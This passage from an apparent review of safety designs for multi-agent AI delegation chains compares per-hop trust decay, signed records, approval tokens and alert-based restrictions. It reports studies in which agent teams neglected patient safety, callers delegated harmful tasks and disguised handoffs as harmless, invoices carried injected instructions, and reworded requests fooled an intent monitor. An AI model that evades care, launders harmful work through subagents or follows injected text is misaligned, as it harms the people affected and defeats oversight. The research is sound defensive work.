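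The last of these is close to what an agent with low latitude does, so lower latitude can make up for a lost prohibition, at least at the moment of acting. But every task in the experiment had a real blocker, so an executor that always stopped would have had a perfect record, and the experiment didn't measure how much legitimate work such caution would delay. If only 5 handoffs in 100 contained a blocker, an agent that always asks would ask people 100 questions, 95 of them needless, while an agent that has the blocker's text would need to ask only 5. The starting figure of 85.2 per cent is also probably too high for ordinary agents, since the executor's instructions told it to treat the handoff as authoritative and not to stop for mere caveats.

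Caution at the end of the chain also does not repair the message. After the authorisation check, 95.3 per cent of the handoffs still had a deactivated blocker, so any other agent that read them would need the same protection. Restoring the text fixed the record for every later reader. The most useful part of the restored text was the plain statement that the agent must stop. In a related test, adding that statement alone cut forbidden actions from 81.2 per cent to zero, while adding only the name of the missing requirement left them at 73.4 per cent.

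The accounts chain shows why reducing trust at each step is a poor substitute for preserving the original instruction. Suppose the manager said to hold any invoice above $20,000, the planner dropped that condition, and two of the eleven invoices are for $30,000 and $44,000. With a decay factor of 0.9 and a payment cap that starts at $50,000, the posting agent's cap is $36,450. It pays the $30,000 invoice and stops at the $44,000 one, although the manager wanted to hold both. If the department uses a threshold of 0.8 instead of a cap, the agent asks about all eleven invoices. The manager will probably catch the two large ones, but has to go through the other nine as well.

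Now suppose the orchestrator itself drops the condition and calls the posting agent directly. After one hop the posting agent has a latitude of 0.9 and a cap of $45,000, so it pays all eleven invoices under either version of the rule. Decay restricts agents least at the start of a chain, where Zeng and Ao and colleagues found the largest losses. An agent that could read the manager's own message would hold two invoices and pay the other nine at any hop.

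Many conditions govern something other than whether to act. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) sorts the conditions that summaries can drop into five types: what a system may do, what information it may reveal, how it must do the work, which of several acceptable options it should prefer, and what form its output should take. Giving an agent less latitude mainly helps with the first type. A posting agent that asks before every payment may still put a supplier's bank details in an email, or skip a check against the delivery notes, because it doesn't know that anyone objected to sharing the details or required the check.

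Some products can already pass on the original wording. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), an ordinary subagent in Anthropic's coding tool starts with a fresh context and depends on its caller's brief, while a "fork" inherits everything its caller has seen. Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, tested chains in which every agent saw the original prompt and all earlier answers. Over three agents, a score for unsupported claims fell from 0.422 to 0.272, and factual accuracy fell only from 78.9 to 76.9 per cent. These chains did not collapse as those of Ao and colleagues did, but the experiment had no comparison group without the original prompt, so it can't show that the prompt made the difference.

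The posting agent needs more than the original message. The manager asked for the month's accounts to be closed and never mentioned eleven invoices, so the agent needs the reconciler's message to know what to pay and the manager's message to know the limits. It also needs any later changes, or it may obey a condition the manager has since withdrawn. Long messages cost money to process, and some contain things a subagent shouldn't see, such as salaries. In those cases, a builder could pass on only the sentences that set conditions, copied word for word under a fixed heading. Software should attach them, because an agent might reword them. Where a condition is an exact limit, a signed token of the kind Asor proposes can both carry and enforce it.

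Sometimes the original instructions can't be passed along with the task, for instance when they belong to another company. A reasonable fallback is to reduce an agent's latitude according to how many times the instructions have been reworded since the original text. The size of the reduction should depend on the model and the format. An agent that reads the manager's own words would keep its full latitude even at hop 13, while one that has only a summary of a summary would get less wherever it sits in the chain.

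## Studies of responsibility in teams and chains of agents

An instruction can reach the end of a chain genuine and complete but still lead to a bad action because no agent along the way checked whether it was sensible. The third argument for decay is that this becomes more likely as a chain grows. The further an action is from the person who asked for it, the less anyone checks it and the harder it is to hold anyone accountable, so agents further down the chain should be allowed to do less.

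The argument combines two claims, and either can be true without the other. The first is that agents sharing a job may each check less than an agent working alone. The second is that people may be unable to find out who authorised an action. In the accounts chain, all four agents might handle a duplicate invoice without looking for duplicates, even if the logs are perfect. Or the posting agent might check every invoice thoroughly but keep no record of who asked it to pay.

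### Whether agents in teams take less care

Since the 1960s, psychologists have studied diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in groups to leave a problem to someone else. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked for it in AI agents. They gave the same programming job either to one agent or to a team of nine, in which a manager divided the work among eight coders. They ran the experiment with five of Anthropic's Claude models, using the same model for every agent in a team.

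In one job, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, because catching 27 of the 28 cases among the 100 test patients would cost at least $1,445 per patient. The experiment therefore measured which goal the agents gave up.

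Teams sacrificed more patients than single agents did. The share of cases caught fell by about 59 percentage points with Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, by about 35 with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, by about 5 with Opus 4.1, and by about 1 with Sonnet 4.6. The second job involved a news recommender that had to weigh page views against misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this job, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A builder who measured the loss of care on one task would have learned little about the loss on the other, which makes it hard to choose a decay factor from these results.

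To find out why teams did worse, Srinivasan and colleagues used another model to check the transcripts for whether any agent had tested the finished program on real data, noticed harm to patients, or tried to fix it. With Mythos Preview, teams of nine agents did these things less often than a single agent did. Some agents that noticed a problem left it to a colleague, explained it away or said nothing.

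Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on the sepsis job. Adjusting for the three behaviours cut this difference to 4 points, so the behaviours account for 84 per cent of it. On the news job they account for only 16 per cent, which could be chance. The researchers observed these behaviours rather than assigning them at random, so even the higher figure doesn't prove that they caused the gap. Developers train models to stick to the task they are given, and an agent that goes beyond it can also do damage, so the coders were not simply careless.

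### Which remedies worked

The table shows how much each arrangement raised the average safety score above that of an ordinary team, in percentage points.

| Arrangement | Sepsis job | News job |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 12.4 |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Team with both a lead and a document | 31.8 | 8.5 |

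The safety lead was a coder whom the manager made responsible for the whole program and allowed to change any colleague's files. The safety document, which the manager wrote before dividing the work, stated the safety requirements for the finished program. Using both was the most reliable remedy. The lead alone worked well on the sepsis job but made no clear difference on the news job. The document didn't make agents test more or find more problems, so it probably worked by making each coder's decisions more cautious.

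Having agents review each other's work did not reliably close the gap, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The effect of group chats varied widely. On the sepsis job, a chat raised Mythos Preview's score by 54 points and lowered Opus 4.6's by 3. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole program also failed on that job, as did requiring coders to report any concern to the manager. Making one agent responsible worked better than making all eight responsible. Sun and colleagues' results support this, since forbidden actions were most frequent after handoffs that left an approval to the next agent without naming anyone.

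A decay rule would have treated all eight coders alike, because each was one hop from the manager, but the remedy that worked gave one coder more authority than the others. Giving the coders less latitude might also have helped, by making them stop and ask even when they hadn't noticed a problem. But the person they asked would have been relying on a team that often hadn't tested its own program.

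Srinivasan and colleagues did not vary the length of the chain, so their results are more direct evidence for assigning responsibility than for decay. Their closest test compared a flat team with one in which a partner delegated through four managers. The agents wrote consulting proposals, which another model scored for ethics from 1 to 7. With Opus 4.7 and instructions that put business first, the flat team scored 0.81 below a single agent and the layered team 0.95 below. However, many runs had no score. When the researchers kept only the scenarios with complete data, the gaps were 0.68 and 0.51, so the layered team scored higher than the flat one.

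Even one handoff can make a caller less careful. In *Delegated Misalignment*, Ying, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave six models 49 harmful tasks, with and without the option of passing them to a subagent on the same model. DeepSeek-V3.2 refused 41 per cent of the tasks when it worked alone and 10 per cent when it could delegate. The share of tasks fully carried out rose from 31 to 78 per cent. That share also rose for three other models, but it fell for Kimi-K2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (from 20 to 4 per cent for Sonnet). The callers were also under pressure to get results, which makes the comparison slightly unfair. Without that pressure, the DeepSeek pair carried out 47 per cent of the tasks, still well above the single agent's 31 per cent.

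This experiment also had only one hop, so it can't show whether a second or tenth hop makes things worse. If callers relax because they have someone to hand the work to, the full loss could appear at the first handoff. The posting agent, which gets the least trust under a decay rule, is the only agent in the accounts chain with no agent after it to rely on. It might still assume that the agents before it had done the checking.

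### Whether people can trace an authorisation

*Intelligent AI Delegation*, by three researchers at Google DeepMind, argues more fully that the length of a chain itself weakens accountability. A person can't reasonably audit an agent many hops away, so a long chain may create what the paper calls an "accountability vacuum". The researchers also borrow the term "zone of indifference" from management theory, where it means the range of instructions that people carry out without thinking them over. They argue that current models comply with almost anything that doesn't trigger their safety training, so a small misunderstanding can pass through many agents, each acting as "an unthinking router". The paper is a proposal and reports no experiments.

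The paper proposes making each agent answer to its caller for everything done further down the chain, rather than steadily reducing agents' latitude. Each agent would also pass up signed reports on its subagents' work. At certain points, called "liability firebreaks", an agent would have to either accept full liability for whatever follows or stop and get fresh authority from a person. The researchers want stricter firebreaks for actions that nobody can undo, so a payment might need one at the first hop, while a draft email might not need one even at the tenth. An AI agent can't pay compensation itself, so its acceptance of liability is meaningful only if a company backs it or has put up money in advance.

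*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* uses the term "attribution gap" for actions that agents take with valid credentials but that nobody can trace to a task a person authorised. Such actions are hard to spot because they pass every formal check. The review cites a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and the software company Strata, in which only 28 per cent of organisations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor in all their computing environments. It infers that, if the survey is representative, about three-quarters of deployments lack this kind of accountability. That inference is too strong, because an organisation that can trace actions in most but not all of its systems also falls outside the 28 per cent.

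Most published examples of lost authority are hypothetical. An O'Reilly article describes an assistant that has one agent summarise a financial report and another email the highlights. The logs show which service called which, but not whether anyone allowed the email agent to read the report. In *SentinelAgent*, a design for government systems, Patil (2026) imagines agents from several organisations recommending that a citizen be refused benefits because one agent misread a laboratory result. Investigators can't tell where the mistake arose or who gave access to the medical records. These cases show how tracing could fail but give no evidence of how often it does. In the O'Reilly example, the email agent is only one hop from the assistant, so the problem is a missing record rather than a long chain.

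The same O'Reilly article says each subagent should have fewer permissions than its caller, "never the same set", but one of its examples doesn't fit that rule. A payer asks a bookkeeping agent to arrange a payment, and the bookkeeping agent asks a banking agent to make it. The article recommends that only the banking agent be able to move money, which gives it a power its caller lacks. This is sensible, but the banking agent would need a separate grant of authority, as Sharma and Shah propose.

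Length does matter if every agent keeps its own log, because the chance of a gap grows with each hop, as the chance of a compromise does. If each hop independently leaves a usable entry 95 per cent of the time, an auditor could reconstruct only about 60 per cent of ten-hop chains. A record that travels with the task avoids much of this problem, because the last agent can check for missing entries before it acts.

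### How a signed record works

Dalugoda (2026) describes one such record in *HDP*, which his company Helixar has also submitted as a proposed internet standard. The record relies on digital signatures, which are codes that only the holder of a private key can produce but anyone with the matching public key can check.

When the finance manager starts the accounts chain, the system records who the manager is, what the manager authorised, any limits, and when the authority expires. It then signs this opening statement. Each handoff adds a numbered entry with the agent's identity, the time and a short summary of the action. The signature on each entry covers that entry, the opening signature and all earlier entries. If someone changes the planner's entry, its signature no longer matches, and neither does any signature after it. The posting agent can check all of this without contacting a central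 server, and Dalugoda estimates that a ten-hop record takes less than two milliseconds.

The chaining protects the middle of the record better than its end. If someone deletes the newest entries, the remaining signatures still match, so a compromised reconciler could delete entries to make itself look closer to the manager unless the issuer keeps its own copy. In the first version of HDP, every signature uses the key of the system that issued the record, so an entry shows that this system recorded a handoff but not which agent made it.

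*Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a draft by staff at Alibaba, Cisco and Okta, proposes two signatures for each handoff, a compulsory one from the authorisation server and a recommended one from the delegating agent. If both sign, neither can invent or deny a handoff on its own. The draft also applies a ceiling by requiring each handoff's permissions to be no broader than the last. It expires on 8 December 2026 unless someone renews it.

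None of these signatures shows that anyone judged the instruction. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* distinguishes between proving that the holder of a key signed something and proving that a person understood and intended a particular action. The manager signed off on closing the month's accounts and may never have thought about the eleven invoices. The entries from the planner and the reconciler would show that both passed the work on, but not whether either looked for duplicates. According to the review, more cryptography can't provide the second kind of proof. The review suggests having a person approve important actions, or formally proving that an action falls within the original instruction.

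Software meant to judge intent is still easy to fool. Patil pairs a record of this kind with a language model that compares each subtask with the original request. After extra training, this model caught 88 per cent of malicious handoffs in one test. When attackers carefully reworded their requests, it caught 3 out of 23, and the record of the other 20 would be complete and correctly signed.

A full transcript can also leave out the reason for a decision. In *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains* (2026), researchers planted a coordinated set of social media comments to sway one agent's judgement. The comments changed its conclusions, and some of the shift carried over to later agents. But the agents almost never repeated the comments' claims, so an auditor reading their messages would probably not have found the cause.

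### Records, approvals and lower latitude

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* points out that a log written after an action can't prevent an irreversible effect. If the posting agent pays a fraudster, the log may identify the agent that was deceived, but the money is still gone. Decay can act earlier by making the posting agent ask for approval before paying, and whoever approves the payment becomes responsible for it.

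Checking a travelling record can also stop an action. Dalugoda recommends that the last agent verify the whole record before it acts, so a payment with no traceable authoriser would not go through. The OAuth draft recommends asking a person before a first handoff to an unfamiliar agent, a handoff to another organisation, or a high-risk operation such as a financial transaction. It allows exceptions where the user has already approved that kind of handoff. These checks apply when a record is missing or the consequences are serious, and a well-documented chain doing routine work can run at full latitude however long it is.

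Telling an agent that others will trace its actions might also make it more careful, but the evidence is mixed. Ying and colleagues warned callers that the system would log everything their subagents did and hold the callers responsible. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the share of tasks passed on with their harmful intent intact fell from 65 to 6 per cent, and the share fully carried out fell from 78 to 22 per cent. With GPT-5, the share fully carried out rose from 37 to 53 per cent. The researchers suggest that GPT-5 tried harder to make its handoffs look harmless, which made the subagent less likely to refuse. The rise was eight tasks out of 49, so chance may explain part of it.

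Asking a person for approval doesn't guarantee a careful review either. *Intelligent AI Delegation* warns that people who get too many requests start to approve them by habit, and that a company may place someone in a chain merely to take the blame. Under the finance department's decay rule, the manager would be asked about every payment, including routine ones. After a few months, the record might show a named person approving each payment when nobody had really looked at any of them. Tight depth limits can even make records worse if developers respond by letting several agents share one set of credentials.

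Lower latitude makes more sense when the record is missing and the builder can't get it. Suppose the reconciler belongs to an outside accounting firm that won't disclose which agents it used. The posting agent can't tell whether the instruction passed through one agent or six, so it can't apply per-hop decay. It can still see that the record is incomplete and ask the manager before paying.

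## Experience with limits on delegation, and designs that avoid their cost

Limits on AI agent chains are new, but security engineers have restricted delegation between people and programs for decades. Some report that people bypass limits that stop them from doing their jobs, and that the workaround can be less safe than the delegation would have been. Several recent designs are meant to protect long chains without reducing trust at every hop.

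### What happens at the limit

*Blocking Delegation is an Anti-pattern* (Karp, 2026) draws on long experience with capability-based security, in which a program may take an action if it holds an unforgeable token for it. Suppose a company lets its partners pass a permission through at most three hops, which is enough for all of them at first. Then one partner adds a security step, in which another program countersigns each request, without telling the company. The chain now has one hop too many and the service breaks, although the change was meant to make it safer. Karp attributes the failure to the company's assumption that it knew how its partners' systems worked inside.

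A limit can also prevent people from being careful. Suppose a user at the last permitted hop is allowed to query and update a database, and wants to run a query using a program they only half trust. The safe course is to give the program permission only to query, but that would take another hop, so the limit forbids it. The user might then hand over their own credential, which also lets the program change the data in the user's name. Because both use the same credential, the log can't show which of them acted. If the system prevents credential sharing, the user can still submit the program's requests as their own.

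Karp would replace the block with a request, such as "Please do not delegate". People who need to break the policy would give a reason, and the system would log the exception, so the company could see where its policy interferes with work. This would probably work less well with AI agents, because a model can produce a plausible reason for almost anything, so someone would have to read the log.

Engineers had a similar argument in the 1990s when they designed SPKI, a system of digital certificates that grant permissions. *SPKI Certificate Theory* (Ellison et al., 1999) describes three camps: one wanted no control over delegation, one wanted a yes-or-no switch, and one wanted a maximum number of hops. The original design had a maximum, but the group dropped it because nobody could predict the right depth. A user might always need one more level, for example to create a temporary key for a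 laptop. The group also noted that a depth limit does little to stop a permission from spreading, since each holder can still pass it to any number of others.

The group settled on the switch. Those who wanted no control had warned that people who can't delegate may lend out their private keys or run a proxy, and Karp raises the same objection. Ellison and colleagues replied that users would probably value their keys too much to lend them, or that hardware would prevent copying. They conceded that neither would prevent a proxy, although a lack of network access might. AI agents usually have network access, so that safeguard would seldom apply to them.

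Both sources offer expert testimony rather than measurements. Karp reports seeing such workarounds many times as a consultant but gives no counts or named cases, and the SPKI document records a working group's reasoning. Both also concern permissions, so not every point applies to latitude.

### Which objections apply to decay

Per-hop decay has the same problem of predicting depth as a depth limit, because a decay factor sets a depth limit for each action that has a threshold, as the reach formula showed. With a factor of 0.9 and a threshold of 0.7, a payment can go ahead at the third hop, where latitude is 0.729. If a partner adds a countersignature, the payment moves to the fourth hop and is blocked, because latitude there is 0.656. Decay penalises this safeguard just as it penalised the added reviewer. It does less damage than a depth limit, though, because actions with lower thresholds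 can continue.

Karp's database example is mostly a problem for depth limits. Decay always allows another hop, so the user could pass on the query permission alone. The half-trusted program would have slightly less latitude than the user, but probably enough to run a query.

Decay, unlike a ceiling rule, gives developers a reason to share credentials. In the original accounts chain, the reconciler has a latitude of 0.81 and the posting agent 0.729, and the finance department requires 0.8 for payments. If a developer lets the posting agent log in as the reconciler, the software treats the two as one agent with 0.81 and allows the payments. The chain is no safer, and the log now attributes the payments to the wrong agent. Merging the two agents would have the same effect on latitude, but the agent that reads suppliers' invoices could then also pay them.

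Decay, like a depth limit, doesn't limit how many subagents one agent can call. If an orchestrator calls 50 subagents directly, each gets a trust level of 0.9. This matters if the builder wants to stop authority from spreading, but less if the builder wants to discount doubtful instructions, since each subagent's instruction has passed through only one hop.

### How deep real chains run

Decay does little harm if chains are short, and the available data suggests many are. In *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield*, Rong He (2026) analysed 7,244 sessions with two coding tools, Claude Code and Codex. Only 7.8 per cent of the sessions used a subagent, and no subagent called another. With a decay factor of 0.9, every subagent would have had a latitude of 0.9.

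Limits built into the tools may be part of the reason. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, describes one called Hermes that allows a single level of subagents unless the user changes a setting. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) reports that Codex's command-line version sets a maximum depth and removes the delegation tools from any agent that reaches it. The session data therefore can't show how deep chains would go without limits. Current limits range from one hop in Hermes to four in Asor's example, so designers don't agree on the right depth.

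Deeper chains may also bring little benefit. Rong He modelled how many of the facts found by the lowest agents are lost before they reach the top agent, and weighed that loss against the risk of errors building up in the top agent's memory. At the task sizes in the data, the best arrangement had two or three tiers of agents, which means one or two hops. Latitude after two hops would be 0.81, still above the finance department's threshold for payments.

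Counting every message between agents gives much higher figures. In 1,012 recorded runs of five multi-agent systems, the median number of handoffs ranged from 4 to 17, depending on the system, and the longest run had 91. These totals include agents looping, so they don't measure levels of delegation. A decay rule has to count levels, because one that treated every message as a hop would cut latitude to 0.17 after 17 messages, even if two agents were only discussing the same task.

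Rong He estimated from the same runs that about one brief in sixteen goes off target. A builder could use the corresponding chance of a sound handoff, 0.939, as a decay factor for ordinary misunderstandings. But most of the evidence for this rate comes from one system, and failing runs tend to contain extra handoffs, which makes each handoff harder to assess.

Figures for business pipelines are harder to find. *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) uses chains one to four levels deep, but only as settings for a stress test. The long legitimate pipelines that decay would hinder are thus mostly rare or not yet built. The benefit of decay is equally uncertain, because it also depends on chains being long.

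### The accounts chain at ten hops

Suppose the finance manager now works for a group of companies, and the request to close the accounts passes through agents for the region, the subsidiary and several departments. The reconciler, at the fourth hop, reads the suppliers' invoices. The sixth hop goes to an outside accounting firm that won't say which agents it used. The posting agent is at the tenth hop and has eleven invoices to pay, two of them for more than $20,000.

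Under a plain ceiling, the posting agent can have full latitude and pay all eleven invoices without asking. With a decay factor of 0.9, its latitude is 0.35, below the threshold of 0.8, so it asks the manager about every invoice. The designs below fall between these two.

### Discounting only the hops that nobody can verify

A builder can leave latitude unchanged at hops with a complete, verifiable record and reduce it at the others. With a factor of 0.9 for each unverifiable hop, the posting agent has a latitude of 0.9 and pays. But the accounting firm's single hop might conceal six agents, and six hops at 0.9 would reduce latitude to 0.53. A harsher factor for undisclosed hops, such as 0.5, therefore makes more sense, and the posting agent would then ask before paying. If the firm later supplied signed records, the agent could pay without asking, so this design rewards partners for being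 open.

The builder has to be strict about what counts as verified. In *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems*, Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska (2026) simulated a health insurance claim passing from a client through a patient's agent and a hospital's agent to an insurer's agent. Each sender signed its own requests, and a separate record set out what the patient's agent had authorised. The researchers tried 15 forms of tampering, such as impersonating a sender, changing the amount or reusing an old request, and the software rejected 14. It missed an added permission to approve reimbursements because the check on the delegation path covered only who was in the chain and in what order.

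A further test exposed a more serious weakness. All the parties that created or checked the authorisation record used the same secret key. The hospital's agent used that key to rebuild the record with the maximum claim raised from €120 to €9,000, then signed the request as itself. The insurer's software accepted it. Every handoff was authentic, but the amount was no longer the one the patient's agent had authorised. A hop can be treated as verified only if the last agent can check the original authorisation using a signature that no intermediary can produce.

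The full set of these checks took a median of only about 5 milliseconds in Donno and colleagues' local test. But the experiment used a fixed chain of four known parties, and it tested verification, not reducing trust in hops that fail it.

Checking signatures also can't detect whether an agent has misunderstood its instructions or been deceived. If agents misunderstand one brief in sixteen, only about 53 per cent of instructions would pass through ten correctly signed hops without being misunderstood.

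### Stricter rules for costly actions

Another approach leaves latitude unchanged and requires approval for actions that would do serious harm if they were wrong. Muruaga gives each action an impact score, a weighted sum of how irreversible it is, how much it affects and how sensitive the data is. For actions above a set score, the software requires a single-use approval token that covers only that action with those exact details. In Muruaga's tests, the software rejected tokens that had expired, had already been used or were presented with altered details.

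If the finance department requires approval for payments above $20,000, the posting agent pays nine invoices and asks about two, whether it is at the first hop or the tenth. The threshold also restores the manager's original condition if an agent dropped it, but only because the department happened to choose the same figure. A fraudster who knows the threshold could avoid the check by sending an invoice for $19,000.

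Checking where payment details came from would help with smaller frauds. *AGENTCAP* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) describes software that marks some sources as trusted, such as the user's request and selected company records, and others as untrusted, such as the text of a document. It refuses a payment if the recipient appears only in untrusted text. A new bank account hidden in an invoice would fail this check at any hop, while a supplier already in the trusted records would pass. This addresses the attack more directly than counting the hops since the reconciler read the invoice.

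### Fresh confirmation from the person who asked

The manager's approval can also restore latitude that the chain has lost. Under the 0.9 rule, the posting agent starts with a latitude of 0.35. It sends the manager one list of the eleven suppliers with their amounts and bank accounts, and once the manager confirms it, the agent's latitude for those payments returns to 1. If the agent then calls a bank agent, that agent has 0.9 rather than 0.31 and can complete the payments. Only the payments need such high latitude, so one question is enough for the ten-hop chain.

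If the manager confirmed the plan at the third hop, before the reconciler had read the invoices, the approval would cover payments that nobody had specified. The manager also needs to see the actual payment details, not an agent's description of them. Muruaga's tokens ensure that the software carries out exactly what the manager approved, but not that the manager read it. For the largest payments, the department could require two people to approve, which is one of the forms of delegation that Ibrahim and Li describe.

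Muruaga's tests give some idea of how requiring approval affects ordinary tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted 949 combinations of an ordinary task and an attack, with and without the full set of protections. With the protections, the share of ordinary tasks completed fell by 13.9 percentage points when the software refused every action that needed approval, and by 8.6 points when a simulated person could approve those actions. Approval recovered about 5 points, and the other protections accounted for the rest of the loss. The tests didn't measure the person's time or vary the number of hops.

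### Budgets that travel down the chain

The same design gives every task a budget with six ceilings, which cover the number of hops, the total "blast radius" of the resources used, the number of irreversible effects, the sensitivity of the data, combinations of actions across different domains, and computing cost. Whatever an agent's callers have already used counts against its ceilings. With a ceiling of eleven irreversible effects, the posting agent could pay the eleven invoices but not a twelfth.

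Muruaga proves that an agent's potential damage can't exceed its caller's if no ceiling rises along the chain. This is a ceiling rule, since the proof allows ceilings to stay level. But the suggested default multiplies the blast-radius ceiling by 0.7 at every hop, so the limit on potential harm decays. Muruaga calls 0.7 conservative and doesn't derive it.

The default, which multiplies the ceiling by 0.7 at each hop, is severe. Muruaga's example scores are 0.14 for a user's calendar entry, 0.40 for a shared team document and 0.78 for sending an email outside the company. If the orchestrator starts with a ceiling of 1, its subagent has 0.7 and already can't send the email. Agents lose access to the team document after the second hop and to the calendar entry after the fifth. At the tenth hop the ceiling is 0.028.

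The builder could compensate by raising the orchestrator's starting ceiling. For the tenth agent to send one outside email, that ceiling would need to be about 27.6, which would let the orchestrator send 35 such emails itself. A steep decay factor can therefore lead the builder to give the first agents far more authority than they need. Keeping the ceiling the same at every step would avoid this.

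Muruaga tested the software on 99 scenarios with chains of two to eight hops. It gave the expected answer in all of them, allowing 23 and refusing 76. This shows that the software applies its rules correctly, but not that 0.7 is better than 1. In a separate set of attacks, the design blocked every attempt to steal data, but 60 per cent of attacks that needed only one harmful action within the agent's permissions succeeded.

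Other budgets depend on how many agents share them. *Trust Computation for the TrustChain Bilateral Ledger Protocol* (Iftode, 2026) proposes a standard in which agents earn trust scores from signed records of their past dealings. An agent working on another's behalf, however far down the chain, gets the score of the agent at the top divided by the number of delegations that top agent has active. If the orchestrator has a score of 0.9 and has called only the planner, every agent below it gets 0.9. If it calls two more agents alongside the planner, every agent below it gets 0.3.

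The aim is to stop an agent from multiplying its trust by delegating. But read literally, the formula counts only delegations made at the top, so the planner could call 20 reconcilers and each would still get 0.9. Under a separate depth limit, the first delegation can permit at most two further levels, and the allowance must shrink each time, so a chain can have three hops below the orchestrator. The original accounts chain just fits, while the ten-hop version stops at the fourth hop. Iftode reports more than 900 tests of the software's correctness, but none shows whether dividing trust this way makes agents safer. The draft expires on 11 December 2026 unless someone renews or replaces it.

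*L3M* (2026), a design for agents that extend their own abilities, avoids the gap in Iftode's formula by treating the budget as a loan. A caller can lend a subagent up to its own remaining budget, and gets the loan back when the subagent finishes. A planner with 100 units could lend 5 to each of 20 reconcilers, or all 100 to one. This rule limits breadth at every level without penalising length, because a ten-hop chain could pass the whole budget to its last agent.

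### Reducing latitude at signs of trouble

Builders can also wait for evidence that something is wrong before restricting agents. In *Agent-ZTA*, a security alert can reduce how much of its delegated authority an agent may use. Suppose a monitor reports that the reconciler has read an invoice containing a hidden instruction. The company's policy could block payments that depend on the reconciler's work but still allow agents to read the ledger. A separate branch handling payroll could continue as before. The alert also triggers a review of work further up the chain that depends on the reconciler. If the problem clears, agents can regain authority up to their original maximum.

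When there is no alert, the posting agent has as much authority at the tenth hop as at the first. But the design can still make long chains less reliable, because by default the software refuses an action if a required status report is missing or out of date. If a payment depends on reports from ten agents, and each report arrives on time in 99 per cent of cases, nearly 10 per cent of payments would fail for that reason alone. The paper works through examples by hand and reports no experiment.

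Suresh and Gao built and tested a system of this kind. Each agent starts with a trust score of 0.8. A suspicious action or a refused request multiplies the score by 0.7, so three in a row lower it to 0.56, then 0.39, then 0.27. By default, the agent can no longer change anything after the second, and the software isolates it after the third. Each normal action then raises the score by 1 per cent of the gap between it and 1.

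Recovery is slow at these settings. The example banking policy requires a score of 0.8 to send money, and agents start at 0.8. If an agent's first request is an honest mistake and the software refuses it, the agent needs 79 normal actions before it can send money. A builder could reduce this delay by lowering the payment threshold slightly or by not counting harmless refusals.

On AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on agents doing office, banking and travel tasks, the complete system with GPT-5.4 cut the share of successful attacks from 33 per cent to zero. The share of ordinary tasks completed, in runs without attacks, fell by 7.2 percentage points. These figures cover all the protections together, including the check on payment details, so they don't show how much the trust score contributed. Suresh and Gao also tried 23 settings for the score. The software isolated a misbehaving agent after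 1 to 10 suspicious actions, and the legitimate request in each trial went through.

In this system, a subagent can have the same spending and time limits as its caller, and only the number of remaining hops has to shrink. The example policy permits a depth of three, so the ten-hop chain would need a higher setting.

The weak point of both designs is that they rely on detecting attacks. A well-disguised attack raises no alert, so latitude isn't reduced. Per-hop decay reduces latitude whether or not anyone notices a problem.

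### How the designs compare

None of these projects tested its design against per-hop decay on the same chain, so the table's ratings are based mainly on how each design works. The last column gives the evidence so far.

| Design | Compromise | Paraphrase loss | Accountability | Usability at ten hops | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory limit with logged exceptions | Little protection | No help | Good if someone reads the log | High | Proposed from experience |
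| Discount at unverifiable hops | Responds to missing proof, misses deceived agents | No help | Strong | High if partners supply records | Verification tested with four parties, discount untested |
| Approval for high-stakes actions | Limits large losses, misses small frauds | Catches some costly errors | Strong for approved actions | High | Tested on benchmarks, without varying hops |
| Fresh confirmation | Strong if the person checks the details | Strong for the details shown | Strong | One question per batch | Tokens tested, human attention untested |
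| Blast-radius ceiling with a factor of 0.7 | Limits damage | Limits damage only | Depends on separate records | Very low | Software tested at 2 to 8 hops |
| Trust divided by number of delegations | Little protection | No help | Good, with signed records | None, since the chain is too long | Software tested for correctness only |
| Reductions after alerts | Strong if detected | Helps only if an error raises an alert | Good if alerts are logged | High, apart from false alarms | *Agent-ZTA* proposed, *AGENTCAP* tested |
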